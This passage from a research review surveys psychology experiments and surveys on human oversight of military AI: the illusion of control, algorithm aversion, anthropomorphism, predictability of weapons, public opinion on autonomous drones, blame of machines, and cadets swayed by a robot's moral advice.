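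A meta-analysis also can't correct a flaw that many of its experiments share. The ticket experiments have such a flaw, because people may keep a ticket without thinking it more likely to win. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, offered students a small payment to exchange one lottery ticket for another. Fewer than half agreed, whereas over 90% accepted the same offer for a pen. Their experiments ruled out the explanation that students overestimated their own ticket's chances. The students more likely refused because they would regret giving away a ticket that then won.

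Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran the most thorough test of whether choice creates an illusion of control, with 17 experiments and 10,825 people. In the first nine experiments, people who chose their own lottery number or chocolate were no more optimistic about it than people who received one at random. The measures could detect an effect of real control. When some numbers had better odds, people who could choose bet $0.25 on average and the others bet $0.20. When all the numbers had the same odds, both groups bet $0.18.

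A small effect did appear when participants estimated the chance that a prize was in a particular box. With three boxes, people who had chosen their box gave it a 35.6% chance, and those who had not chosen gave theirs 32.1%. To find the cause, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people for estimates before anyone had a box. About a quarter to a third already thought the boxes had unequal chances, despite having read that they were equal. Given a choice, such people naturally take the box they favour, so the choice results from the false belief and does not cause it.

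*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. Of those who chose a box, 22.0% gave unequal chances, compared with 22.2% of those who received one and 20.7% of those who answered beforehand. Superstition predicted the false beliefs much better than choice did.

Choice alone therefore seems unlikely to cause the illusion. Clark and Wohl reply that real gamblers choose numbers that mean something to them, such as birthdays, and that choice may amplify their beliefs about those numbers. Klusowski and colleagues didn't test familiarity, competition or active involvement, so these could still matter. The evidence on involvement is mixed, however. *Click’n’Roll*, an economics experiment, compared two versions of a risk-taking task, one of which let participants take control of how the uncertainty was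 resolved. This made no detectable difference to the risks they took.

### When people do have control

People have no control over a game of pure chance, so the only mistake they can make about their control is to overestimate it. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore studied people who had some real control. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes one of their tasks, in which participants clicked a mouse and judged how much control their clicks had over the colour of a screen. When clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time, people tended to overestimate their control. When clicks worked 85% of the time, they underestimated it. They were accurate when every click worked, which is probably easy to notice.

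Gino and colleagues conclude that people estimate their control imperfectly, overestimating it when it is low and underestimating it when it is high, but have no general tendency to exaggerate it. If people's guesses fell halfway between the truth and 50%, someone with no control would guess 25%, and someone with 80% control would guess 65%. An experimenter who tested only the first person would report an illusion of control and miss the opposite error in the second.

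Researchers have accused Francesca Gino of falsifying data in several other papers, which she denies. Gino handled all the data files for this paper, according to Don Moore's entry on Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record who handled the data in their joint work. Moore has since helped to repeat the second of the paper's three experiments and reports largely the same result.

If the finding holds, the worry about weapons applies to fewer cases but remains, because operators with very little control are the dangerous case and people in that position overestimate their control. The finding also suggests a danger that the usual warnings omit, which is that operators whose stop button works well may underestimate its effect and so fail to press it in time.

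### A little control over an algorithm

People who distrust software may accept it if they can change its output slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with bonuses for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to take its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions.

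A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's predictions. When they could not adjust them at all, 47% chose to use the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Two percentiles is a tiny change to a prediction that is typically off by 17.5, but allowing it increased use of the model about as much as allowing ten. In a third experiment, people who could adjust by at most 10 percentiles were as satisfied as people who could adjust without limit. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the predictions but do not necessarily want more.

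The participants had real, if slight, control, and the main measure was whether they accepted the model. The effect therefore isn't an illusion of control in the strict sense. In a further experiment, the option to adjust raised acceptance of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41% and of an algorithm's from 46% to 69%, so the effect isn't specific to machines.

The participants benefited from this because the model was better than they were. In the second round of the third experiment, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles, while people who made limited adjustments to the model's forecasts were off by 17.9. An army can't assume that its targeting software will outperform its officers, particularly in a place or against an enemy that is new to the software. If the software is poor, letting officers make small adjustments could lead them to accept recommendations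 they would otherwise have questioned.

### Felt control in an automated cockpit

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, measured how the sense of control changes as machines take over a task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them with particular flying expertise, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, the aircraft had to change heading. The system always detected the conflict, but the remaining work varied:

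| Condition | Who decides the heading | Who enters it | Who presses the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least automated | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | System | Person | Person |
| Third | System | System | Person |
| Fully automated | System | System | System |

After nine conflicts in each condition, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. Berberian and colleagues also used an indirect measure called intentional binding. The delay between an action and its effect tends to seem shorter to people when they act deliberately than when they move involuntarily. Participants therefore estimated the delay between the command and a message reporting whether it had resolved the conflict.

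With each increase in automation, participants felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre and perceived a longer delay, although the difference in perceived delay was not significant at the shortest real delay, 0.75 seconds.

The third condition is the closest to an approval button, since the system works out the answer and the person only presses to carry it out. People in that condition felt less in control than when they entered the heading themselves, but more than when they just watched. The press did have a real effect, because the aircraft didn't turn without it.

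This is partly reassuring, because the participants' sense of control followed their actual involvement. An officer who only presses "approve" may be well aware of contributing little. But the experiment didn't test whether people could recognise a bad heading, so it cannot show whether the control they still felt was justified. The sample was also small, at thirteen people.

### From the lottery ticket to the approval button

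An officer reviewing recommended targets chooses between approving and rejecting, acts by pressing a button, and has practised the procedure many times. So the task has most of the features that Langer thought would make people feel in control. It has these features even if the officer cannot check whether a recommendation is right.

Frequent success could strengthen the illusion of control. In one of Presson's tasks, students judged whether pressing a key turned on a light, which came on 75% of the time whether they pressed or not. Clark and Wohl note that frequent actions and frequent good outcomes encourage people to see a connection that does not exist. An officer who approves 100 recommendations from software that is right 90% of the time will see 90 good results, none of them due to the review. Mapping Ignorance's *The illusion of control* describes a theory that the illusion depends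 on how many times an action and a good outcome coincide, and that people who only watch are as vulnerable as people who act. If so, a supervisor on the loop would also be at risk.

The officer also needs a way to discover that a recommendation is wrong. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece on AI in warfare, argues that oversight may be illusory if the person relies on the same inputs as the machine. If a sensor has mistaken a farm lorry for a launcher, an officer who sees only that sensor's output is likely to repeat the mistake. Very short reviews, such as those described in disputed reports from Gaza, would have much the same effect because the officer would have no time to look at anything else.

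Officers may feel less control than this argument implies. Most of the experiments on choice found no effect, and people in the cockpit felt less control as automation increased. Presson cites a 1990 experiment by Dunn and Wilson in which people were less prone to the illusion when a risky decision had large consequences, as it does when an officer's decision could kill someone. An officer who approves with confidence may also have trusted the software from the start, like the people who already favoured one box. That would be automation bias, and making the officer feel less powerful would not reduce it.

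The participants in these experiments were office workers, students, people recruited online and laboratory staff, not military operators, and most could lose no more than a few dollars. An approval button could plausibly create an illusion of control, but the evidence is indirect.

Some critics apply the idea to the public as well. In the University of Manchester's *Killer robots, free will and the illusion of control* (2018), the roboticist Simon Watson argues that people are comforted by thinking some human is in charge, and that society should see through this illusion and let machines do their work. Langer's experiments offer little support for this, because they concerned people's belief in their influence over their own lottery tickets, not their faith in a stranger's influence over a weapon. The results on adjustable algorithms are more relevant, since they suggest that token control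 may satisfy people. But even if a bias lay behind the demand for human control, that would not refute the arguments for it based on law or responsibility.

### Felt, formal and effective control

People mean three different things by control. Formal control is the authority to approve, reject or stop an attack. Felt control is a person's sense of influencing what happens. Effective control is the person's actual ability to stop attacks that should not happen and allow those that should.

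Formal, felt and effective control do not always occur together. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas panicked less. The dial did nothing, so these patients had only felt control. An officer who sees one still image for ten seconds has full formal control and perhaps a good deal of felt control, but hardly any effective control.

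Design changes can increase operators' sense of control without improving their ability to recognise a system's mistakes. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, by Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, starts from the idea that telling operators what a system is about to do could restore their sense of control and make them more willing to accept its actions. For a targeting system, greater acceptance is an improvement only if operators can still recognise the actions they should refuse.

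Testers can determine formal control from the rules and the software's permissions, and can measure felt control with a questionnaire. To measure effective control, they need a test with known answers. Suppose three officers each review the same 200 recommendations, 40 of which the testers know are mistaken. The numbers below are invented.

| Officer | Recommendations rejected | Mistaken ones among them | Mistaken strikes still approved | Valid targets lost |
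|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 40 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Compares each one with separate video | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

The first measure is how often the review changes the outcome, which is 20% for both the second and third officers. The second measure is how often the change is right, which is 20% for the second officer and 75% for the third. Because 20% of all the recommendations are mistaken, the second officer's rejections are no more accurate than rejecting at random. An army that reported only how often its officers reject recommendations could not tell these two apart.

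The same test could measure the illusion directly. After the session, each officer would estimate how many mistaken strikes they had prevented, and the testers would compare the estimate with the true number. To avoid the flaw that Gino and colleagues identified, some officers would need good information and plenty of time, so that the test could also detect underestimates. Some officers should also judge the target before seeing the software's answer. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people's predictions differed from the model's by an average of 8 percentiles if they had seen the model's prediction first and 19 if they had not.

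Records from real operations are harder to interpret. A low rejection rate may mean that officers approve everything, or that the software rarely makes mistakes. If an officer rejects a target and nobody investigates, the army may never learn whether the rejection was right. Testers could insert known mistakes into exercises, where no approval leads to a strike, but officers who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than they would in war.

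## Experiments on the desire for predictability

An officer who cannot check a recommendation may still hope to know the software well enough to predict what it will do. Experiments have linked this desire for predictability to anthropomorphism, since a machine seems easier to understand when people imagine it has a mind. It is less clear that the same desire explains why people reject good advice from machines.

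### Minds as a way of predicting machines

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three things lead people to anthropomorphise. The first is that people know far more about humans than about machines or animals, so human motives come to mind first as an explanation. The second is loneliness, which leads people to look for company in pets and gadgets. The third is the desire to understand, predict and control their surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Attributing motives to a machine, such as an office printer, gives people a theory about when it will fail.

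If people see minds in things partly because they want to predict them, unpredictable things should seem more mindlike, and treating a thing as if it had a mind should make it seem more predictable. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested both ideas in six studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010). In the first, a survey of 112 students, those whose computers gave more trouble were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own, or its own beliefs and desires. This correlation could have other causes, such as how well the students understood computers, so the next four studies varied the machine's behaviour or the person's motives.

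In one experiment, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Half read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. The others read that Clocky would do one or the other. Participants then rated how much each gadget had a mind, intentions, consciousness and emotions. In another experiment, visitors to a Chicago museum asked what they believed was the operating system of a humanoid robot ten yes-or-no questions. Its answers were random, but some visitors got an even mix of yes and no while others got mostly one answer. In a third experiment, some people earned a dollar each time they correctly predicted what a robot in a video would do next, while others only watched.

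| What varied | People | Scale | Mind rating when less predictable, or when paid to predict | Mind rating otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the gadgets | 32 | 1 to 7 | 2.02 | 1.69 |
| Description of the gadgets, with ratings made in a brain scanner | 23 | 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| Mix of the robot's answers | 55 | 1 to 5 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) |
| Payment for predicting the robot | 63 | 1 to 7 | 2.20 | 1.65 |

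The differences are all in the direction the theory predicts, but the ratings are low, so hardly anyone seems to have thought that these machines really had minds. The museum result depends mainly on the robot that kept saying no, since the robot that mostly said yes did not differ significantly from the unpredictable one. The gadget descriptions varied control as well as predictability, because the predictable Clocky was the one its owner could program, so those ratings may partly reflect a lack of control. The payment study avoids this problem because everyone watched the same robot.

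In brain scans, unpredictable gadgets prompted more activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that people use when thinking about other minds. Waytz and colleagues take this as a sign that people who say a gadget has a mind may mean it as more than a metaphor. They also acknowledge that the region has other functions, including processing rewards and prediction errors, so the scans don't prove this.

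The sixth study tested whether anthropomorphism satisfies the desire for predictability that prompts it. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. They were told to think of two of them as having humanlike minds and to describe the other two objectively. They felt they understood and could predict the first two better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study did not test whether their predictions were right. The worry for operators is that anthropomorphizing a machine could make them more confident about what it will do without making them any better at predicting it.

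### Why people reject better forecasts

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), whose experiments gave algorithm aversion its name, found that people often abandoned a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had done better than a human forecaster. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) draws on nine studies with 4,820 participants to offer an explanation other than a dislike of being surprised by a machine.

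They found that people care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a worse one. This is called diminishing sensitivity to error. In an example from Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an account from Dietvorst's university, the gap between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the gap between being off by 10 and being off by 12.

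People who mind each additional minute of error less than the one before can prefer a forecaster with a higher average error. Suppose a program predicts when an enemy convoy will reach a bridge, and is always wrong by 4 minutes. An experienced officer is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 minutes the other half, an average error of 5 minutes. Someone who minds every minute equally should choose the program. But if a person's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the program causes a displeasure of 2 every time, while the officer causes 0 half the time and about 3.2 the other half, an average of about 1.6, so this person prefers the officer.

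In some of Dietvorst and Bharti's studies, participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. The more random the outcomes were, the less often anyone could be exactly right, and the more participants chose their own predictions. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought they had a better chance of a perfect answer. When two models had the same average performance, people preferred the one more likely to be nearly perfect, although it was also more likely to be badly wrong.

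The participants were already turning down the best possible algorithm, so better technology may not persuade people to use algorithms where outcomes are inherently uncertain. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes this conclusion from the paper. War is uncertain in this way because the enemy tries to be hard to predict.

These results fit poorly with a simple desire for predictability, because the participants gave up a consistent forecaster for an erratic one. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that human forecasters are slightly worse on average but "could do anything". People seem to want a forecast that is exactly right, and to accept an unpredictable forecaster for a chance of getting one. This research therefore gives little support to critics who attribute the demand for a human in the loop to a love of predictability. Some people may prefer human judgment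 because it varies more, in the hope that it will be brilliant when it matters.

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) tests the same idea on predictions people make themselves. In one of its 16 studies, 250 people saw how many petals had spots on each of 35 flowers, then predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2 and the most common number was 5. About 68% gave an answer within half a petal of 5, although an answer near the average would have guarded better against a large error. In two of the studies, people who were better with numbers were more likely to choose the most common value, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. Participants may have taken "predict" to mean "name the most likely result", and Dietvorst lists conversational habit among the possible causes.

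However, the representative survey *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* found no sign of diminishing sensitivity when it asked how many errors people would accept from automated decisions. In some areas, such as rejecting suitable job applicants, respondents would accept fewer errors from an algorithm than from a human expert. The survey asked about the number of wrong decisions, whereas Dietvorst and Bharti studied how far a forecast was from the truth. Identifying a target is more like the survey's questions, because a truck either is a rocket launcher or isn't. The preference for a chance of perfection may matter more when officers estimate a time of arrival or the number of civilians in a building.

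### Refusing a good system and trusting an imagined one

Surprise can still lead an officer to reject useful software. Suppose a program identifies targets correctly 95 times in 100, while the analysts it assists are right 90 times. The program then labels a haystack as a rocket launcher, a mistake no analyst would make. The officers conclude that it cannot recognize targets and switch it off. If all mistakes are equally serious, their decision adds five mistakes per 100 identifications.

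*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains why competent systems make errors that look absurd. A machine-learning model gives the answer that is statistically most plausible given its training data. One language model read a riddle that plainly described a surgeon as a boy's father, and answered that the surgeon was his mother. That is the right answer to the usual version of the riddle, which is widespread online and tests whether people assume that surgeons are men. The mistake reveals something about when the model is wrong but is weak evidence about how often, even though it suggests to a person that the model can't read.

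The opposite mistake is to attribute a stable character to a system that has none. *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) applies the theory of Epley and colleagues to soldiers who work alongside machines, such as pilots accompanied by "Loyal Wingman" combat drones. Johnson expects these soldiers to anthropomorphise strongly because machine learning is opaque and they have pressing reasons to understand their partners. Designers also encourage this tendency. *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (Johnson, 2024) notes that human-like cues can help pilots anticipate what an AI system intends, which is useful if the cues match what the system then does.

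If the pilot's theory of the drone doesn't match how the drone works, the pilot may be worse off than with no theory at all. Imagine a drone that breaks off three attacks because dust hides the target. Civilians are nearby each time, so the pilot comes to think of the drone as cautious, but its software takes no account of them. Then, on a clear day with civilians on the road, the drone attacks. The first three attacks had all fitted the pilot's theory, so they gave no warning. A cautious human wingman would probably have held back on the clear day too. A software update could cause a similar surprise by changing the drone's behaviour while its name and voice stay the same.

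Johnson does not describe this error, but warns that people who anthropomorphise a system may treat its statistical outputs as equivalent to human judgment. The argument is mostly conceptual and draws on civilian research. Johnson says there is only anecdotal evidence that anthropomorphism leads to riskier behaviour or accidents, and that this doesn't justify a ban on human-like design. Johnson recommends training soldiers in the benefits and risks. Anthropomorphism may also affect whom soldiers blame when a machine does harm, but that is separate from whether they can predict it.

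Nobody has yet shown which of the two mistakes an unpredictable machine is more likely to cause in combat. The gadget experiment suggests that it could encourage both, since people rated the unpredictable gadgets as more mindlike but less efficient. An officer might see the software as a temperamental colleague and stop listening to it for that reason.

### When the desire is reasonable

Wanting predictability is a bias only when it leads to worse decisions, and sometimes it leads to better ones. For example, one anti-tank weapon might wrongly attack 5 vehicles in 100, all 5 of them bulldozers, while another wrongly attacks 3 in 100 with no known pattern. The second is more accurate on average, but a commander should often prefer the first, because keeping it away from farms and building sites would remove nearly all its errors, and the second has no such remedy.

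It can even be sensible to prefer the forecaster with a chance of being exactly right. If the attack on the bridge works only when the convoy is on it, a program that is always 4 minutes off is useless, and the erratic officer is the better choice. If a 10-minute error would mean hitting a school bus that crosses later, the program is safer. An experiment that scores forecasts by their average error can't capture this, because the consequences of an error depend on the mission.

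*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two kinds of predictability that arguments about weapons often conflate. Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs a task as consistently as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions once they deploy it.

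A weapon can work reliably and still be unpredictable. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar that switches on may work exactly as it did in every test. But the commander who releases it can't say which radar it will hit or when, because the enemy decides which ones to switch on. Knowing the area well doesn't guarantee predictability either. A commander may know every vehicle in a stretch of desert and still be surprised if sand on the camera makes the software fail in a way that no test revealed.

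Legal review needs both kinds of predictability. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers do this before the weapon is in use, so they rely on tests, which are informative only if the weapon will perform the same way later. They must also know what situations the weapon may get into and how it is likely to act in them. Otherwise they can't tell whether the tests covered the right conditions, or what limits on place and time to impose.

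A commander faces the same problem with less time. To judge whether an attack is proportionate, the commander has to anticipate what this weapon will do in this place, which requires operational predictability. That forecast is based on the weapon's record, so it is unreliable if the weapon no longer behaves as it did in tests. The UN expert group removed its references to predictability in September 2026, but these existing duties still depend on it. On-screen explanations may help an operator understand a recommendation, but they can't make the system behave consistently.

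Machine learning makes technical predictability hard to establish. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that developers can't work out in theory how well a model will perform. Developers instead measure its performance on data held back from training and assume that future data will be similar. The model may still produce a confident answer when given something quite unfamiliar. Developers can estimate the model's uncertainty, but no method removes the problem.

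A system with high average accuracy can still fail often over a whole task. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that was correct on 95% of images but needed up to 30 images to check one large item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake across 30 images is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. An officer can reasonably be unimpressed by the software's accuracy per image and ask how often it gets through a whole patrol without an error.

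A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the errors are consistent. If software always mistakes the same kind of truck for a launcher, officers can learn to check those trucks, but if its errors come and go, an officer who has seen it identify a truck correctly can't be sure it will do so again. To tell these cases apart, testers would have to show it the same truck many times, from slightly different angles and in different light, and count how often the answer changed.

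## Experiments and surveys on moral judgment of machines

An officer who could predict exactly what a weapon will do might still think it wrong to let the weapon choose whom to kill. Psychologists have studied this moral objection, as well as two reactions that people easily confuse with it, blaming a machine for harm and taking its advice on a moral question. A person who has one of these reactions doesn't always have the others. Someone who objects to a machine deciding on a strike can still follow its recommendation and blame it afterwards.

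### Machines as moral decision-makers

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) described a drone strike to about 240 people from the United States and Canada. In the scenario, a military drone over Baghdad detected a man in a crowded suburb who matched the description of a known terrorist. Some participants read that Colonel Jones decided to fire, and the others read that CompNet, an autonomous computer system, made the decision. The strike failed to kill the terrorist and killed four children on their way to school. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for the colonel or the computer to make such a decision. Other studies in the series used decisions about driving, parole and surgery.

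| Decision | Rating for a human | Rating for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Releasing prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The strike story described the colonel as having great compassion and CompNet as having none, so it was not neutral. Bigman and Gray repeated the study without those descriptions and found a similar gap, 2.77 against 1.65.

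Another study, with 485 people, tested whether people object only because they expect a machine to decide badly. It included a version in which the strike killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few civilians. Success made the decision more acceptable for both the colonel and the computer, but the gap between them did not shrink significantly. Across both outcomes, the colonel's average rating was 3.53 and the computer's was 1.90.

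Bigman and Gray think the gap is partly due to how people see the machine's mind. Participants rated how much each decision-maker could think and feel, and CompNet scored about 1.1 out of 5 for feeling. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap, but that is only a correlation, and a direct test gave a mixed result. People found a medical computer that spoke in an emotional voice and described its own feelings hardly more acceptable as a decision-maker than a flat-voiced one (2.43 against 2.29). But they rated the emotional computer's capacity to feel at only 1.95, so most of them probably didn't believe it had feelings.

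Keeping a person in charge made more difference. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide whether to operate on the injured child. Only 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor advised by the computer. Most accepted decision support, although the question did not specify how carefully the doctor would weigh the advice.

Accuracy also mattered, but only when people could compare decision-makers. When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose the computer. That share was 72% when the computer's success rate was 95%. In a separate study, each participant read about just one decision-maker, and the computer was no more acceptable with a success rate of 95% than with one of 75%.

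None of these accuracy tests involved weapons. The studies also did not test decisions without moral stakes, so the aversion may extend to machines making decisions of any kind.

### What accuracy does to opinions about weapons

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite opinion polls as evidence of the "dictates of public conscience". The Martens Clause, a provision in the law of armed conflict, rules out means of warfare contrary to those dictates. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that about 55% of American adults opposed such weapons. Military personnel, veterans and their families were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most strongly opposed.

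Answers to a plain question about "killer robots" may reflect a dislike of war in general. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) therefore repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added scenarios in which the weapons were more militarily useful than the alternatives. Opposition fell substantially in these scenarios. Carpenter's reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), disputed that such answers show what the public conscience is.

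*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports the most informative experiment. In June 2022, the researchers asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander suspects that a village contains a training camp and can send either a drone whose human pilot picks the target or one whose computer program does. Only some participants were told how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents.

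With no information about errors, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The other percentages here are approximations calculated from the paper's odds ratios. About 13% preferred the autonomous drone when both drones carried the same risk, and about 60% did when the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians. When the remote-controlled drone was much more likely to hit civilians, the figure was about 65%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

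These figures measure a preference between two drones, not approval of either. Participants could answer "neither", but then had to pick one anyway.

Much of the initial aversion seems to come from a belief that autonomous drones make more errors. Rosendorf and colleagues gave the basic scenario to another 300 people, who put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. In the main experiment, most participants who explained why they preferred the human pilot also mentioned mistakes. But this belief can't fully explain the aversion, because people who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the pilot.

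Responsibility affected participants' choices less than philosophers might expect. Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing did not make participants more willing to use the autonomous drone. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. People who cared more about dignity tended to prefer the pilot, but this tendency was no longer detectable when the autonomous drone was safer for civilians.

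People outside the United States also respond to accuracy. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support was highest in China, but information about risk shifted opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

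### Blaming machines

People may blame a machine for making a decision even if they don't think it should be the one to decide. Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this in *AI in the Sky* (2019) with a dilemma about a missile strike, which Gall and Stanton summarise in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (2024). Launching the missile would stop a terrorist attack but risk a child's life, while cancelling the strike would save the child but risk the attack. Participants judged a human drone pilot, an AI agent or an autonomous drone that had either launched or cancelled the strike.

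Participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while their blame for the AI and the drone was about the same either way. Malle and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to see a machine as part of a social structure. An armed force expects its pilots to launch, which may excuse a pilot who does and make cancelling look like a failure of duty. On this reading, people don't excuse a machine for launching or blame it more for cancelling.

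About 72% of participants were comfortable judging the AI morally, but only 51% felt that way about the drone. The word "drone" may suggest a passive object, while "AI" sounds more like something that acts for reasons. People could therefore blame the same software more or less depending on what its makers call it.

The pattern of blame differs in other dilemmas. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, cite research in which people blamed humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction, a difference that shrank when the robot looked more human. Research on car crashes is also inconsistent. Gall and Stanton mention one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged the automated car more harshly. These findings cannot safely be used to predict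 how much blame the public would place on a particular weapon.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Robert Sparrow's example, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Many participants were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible and partly excused the humans involved, but they also wanted punishment. If a responsibility gap exists, much of the public doesn't recognise it and may demand that someone or something be punished for the deaths anyway.

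### Moral advice from a robot teammate

Tossell and colleagues studied whether people follow a machine's moral advice after working with it. The 62 participants were American military cadets, average age 19, who were taking a course in military strategy. For three months they practised command-and-control tasks with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets a robot assistant with a humanlike face and the other 21 a human one.

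After a final simulation, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which soldiers, civilians or both would die. There were five options.

| Option | Outcome | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers die and all the civilians live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers die and most civilians live | 6 million |
| 3 | Losses are balanced between soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Most civilians die and most soldiers live | 5 million |
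| 5 | All the civilians die and all the soldiers live | 4 million |

The cadets first chose without advice. Their assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured option 5, and they chose again. Finally, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favoured option 1, and they chose a third time.

After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Nearly all of them moved towards the advice, and the median choice rose from option 2 to option 3. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, along with 6 cadets who had not changed the first time. All 34 moved towards protecting civilians. In the end, 42 of the 62 cadets had returned to their original answer or never changed it. Of the other 20, 19 finished with an option that spared more civilians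 than their original choice.

The cadets' explanations were less favourable to the robot than their choices were. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another called the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. Cadets with a human assistant criticised the person instead ("He's an idiot"), and none doubted that their assistant could reason morally. Few cadets in either group said they were just following the advice. Those who accepted the first recommendation usually gave its reasoning as their own, pointing out that fewer people would die. Some accepted that reasoning only partly, including one who avoided the option with the fewest deaths because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

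These remarks agree with the findings of *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025). Across four studies with 2,604 people, it found that the public distrusts advisers who care only about the total outcome, and expects an AI to be that kind of adviser. The cadets expressed the same distrust, but about half of them still changed their answers. Asking officers whether they trust a machine's moral judgment may therefore be a poor way to measure how much it influences them.

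The study has a serious gap, however, because no group answered the dilemma three times without advice. Some cadets might have changed their answers because they were asked again. But repeated asking can't easily explain why nearly everyone moved in the recommended direction, since cadets who were only reconsidering should have moved both ways. The cadets may also have guessed what the researchers expected, or overlooked the death totals until the advice drew attention to them. If they overlooked the totals, a printed reminder would have worked as well as an adviser.

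The advice also came in the same order for everyone. Tossell and colleagues call the return to protecting civilians a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values, but the cadets may equally have been following the latest advice, as they had before. Reversing the order for half of them would have helped to separate these explanations. Every cadet also had three months of teamwork, though one no longer remembered who the assistant was, so the study cannot show whether the teamwork made a difference.

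The evidence that the robot was as persuasive as the human is also weak. The proportions who changed their minds were 49% and 48%, but the groups were so small that the data are compatible with a true difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction. The cadets also read written recommendations from the robot or the person, without facing either one.

Despite these weaknesses, the result is worrying for human control. After reading a short recommendation, cadets with ethical training moved towards options in which millions more civilians die, and most moved back after reading another. If an officer's moral judgment shifts this easily, the order in which software presents its arguments could affect who dies. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values at the same time.

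### Moral buffering and the moral crumple zone

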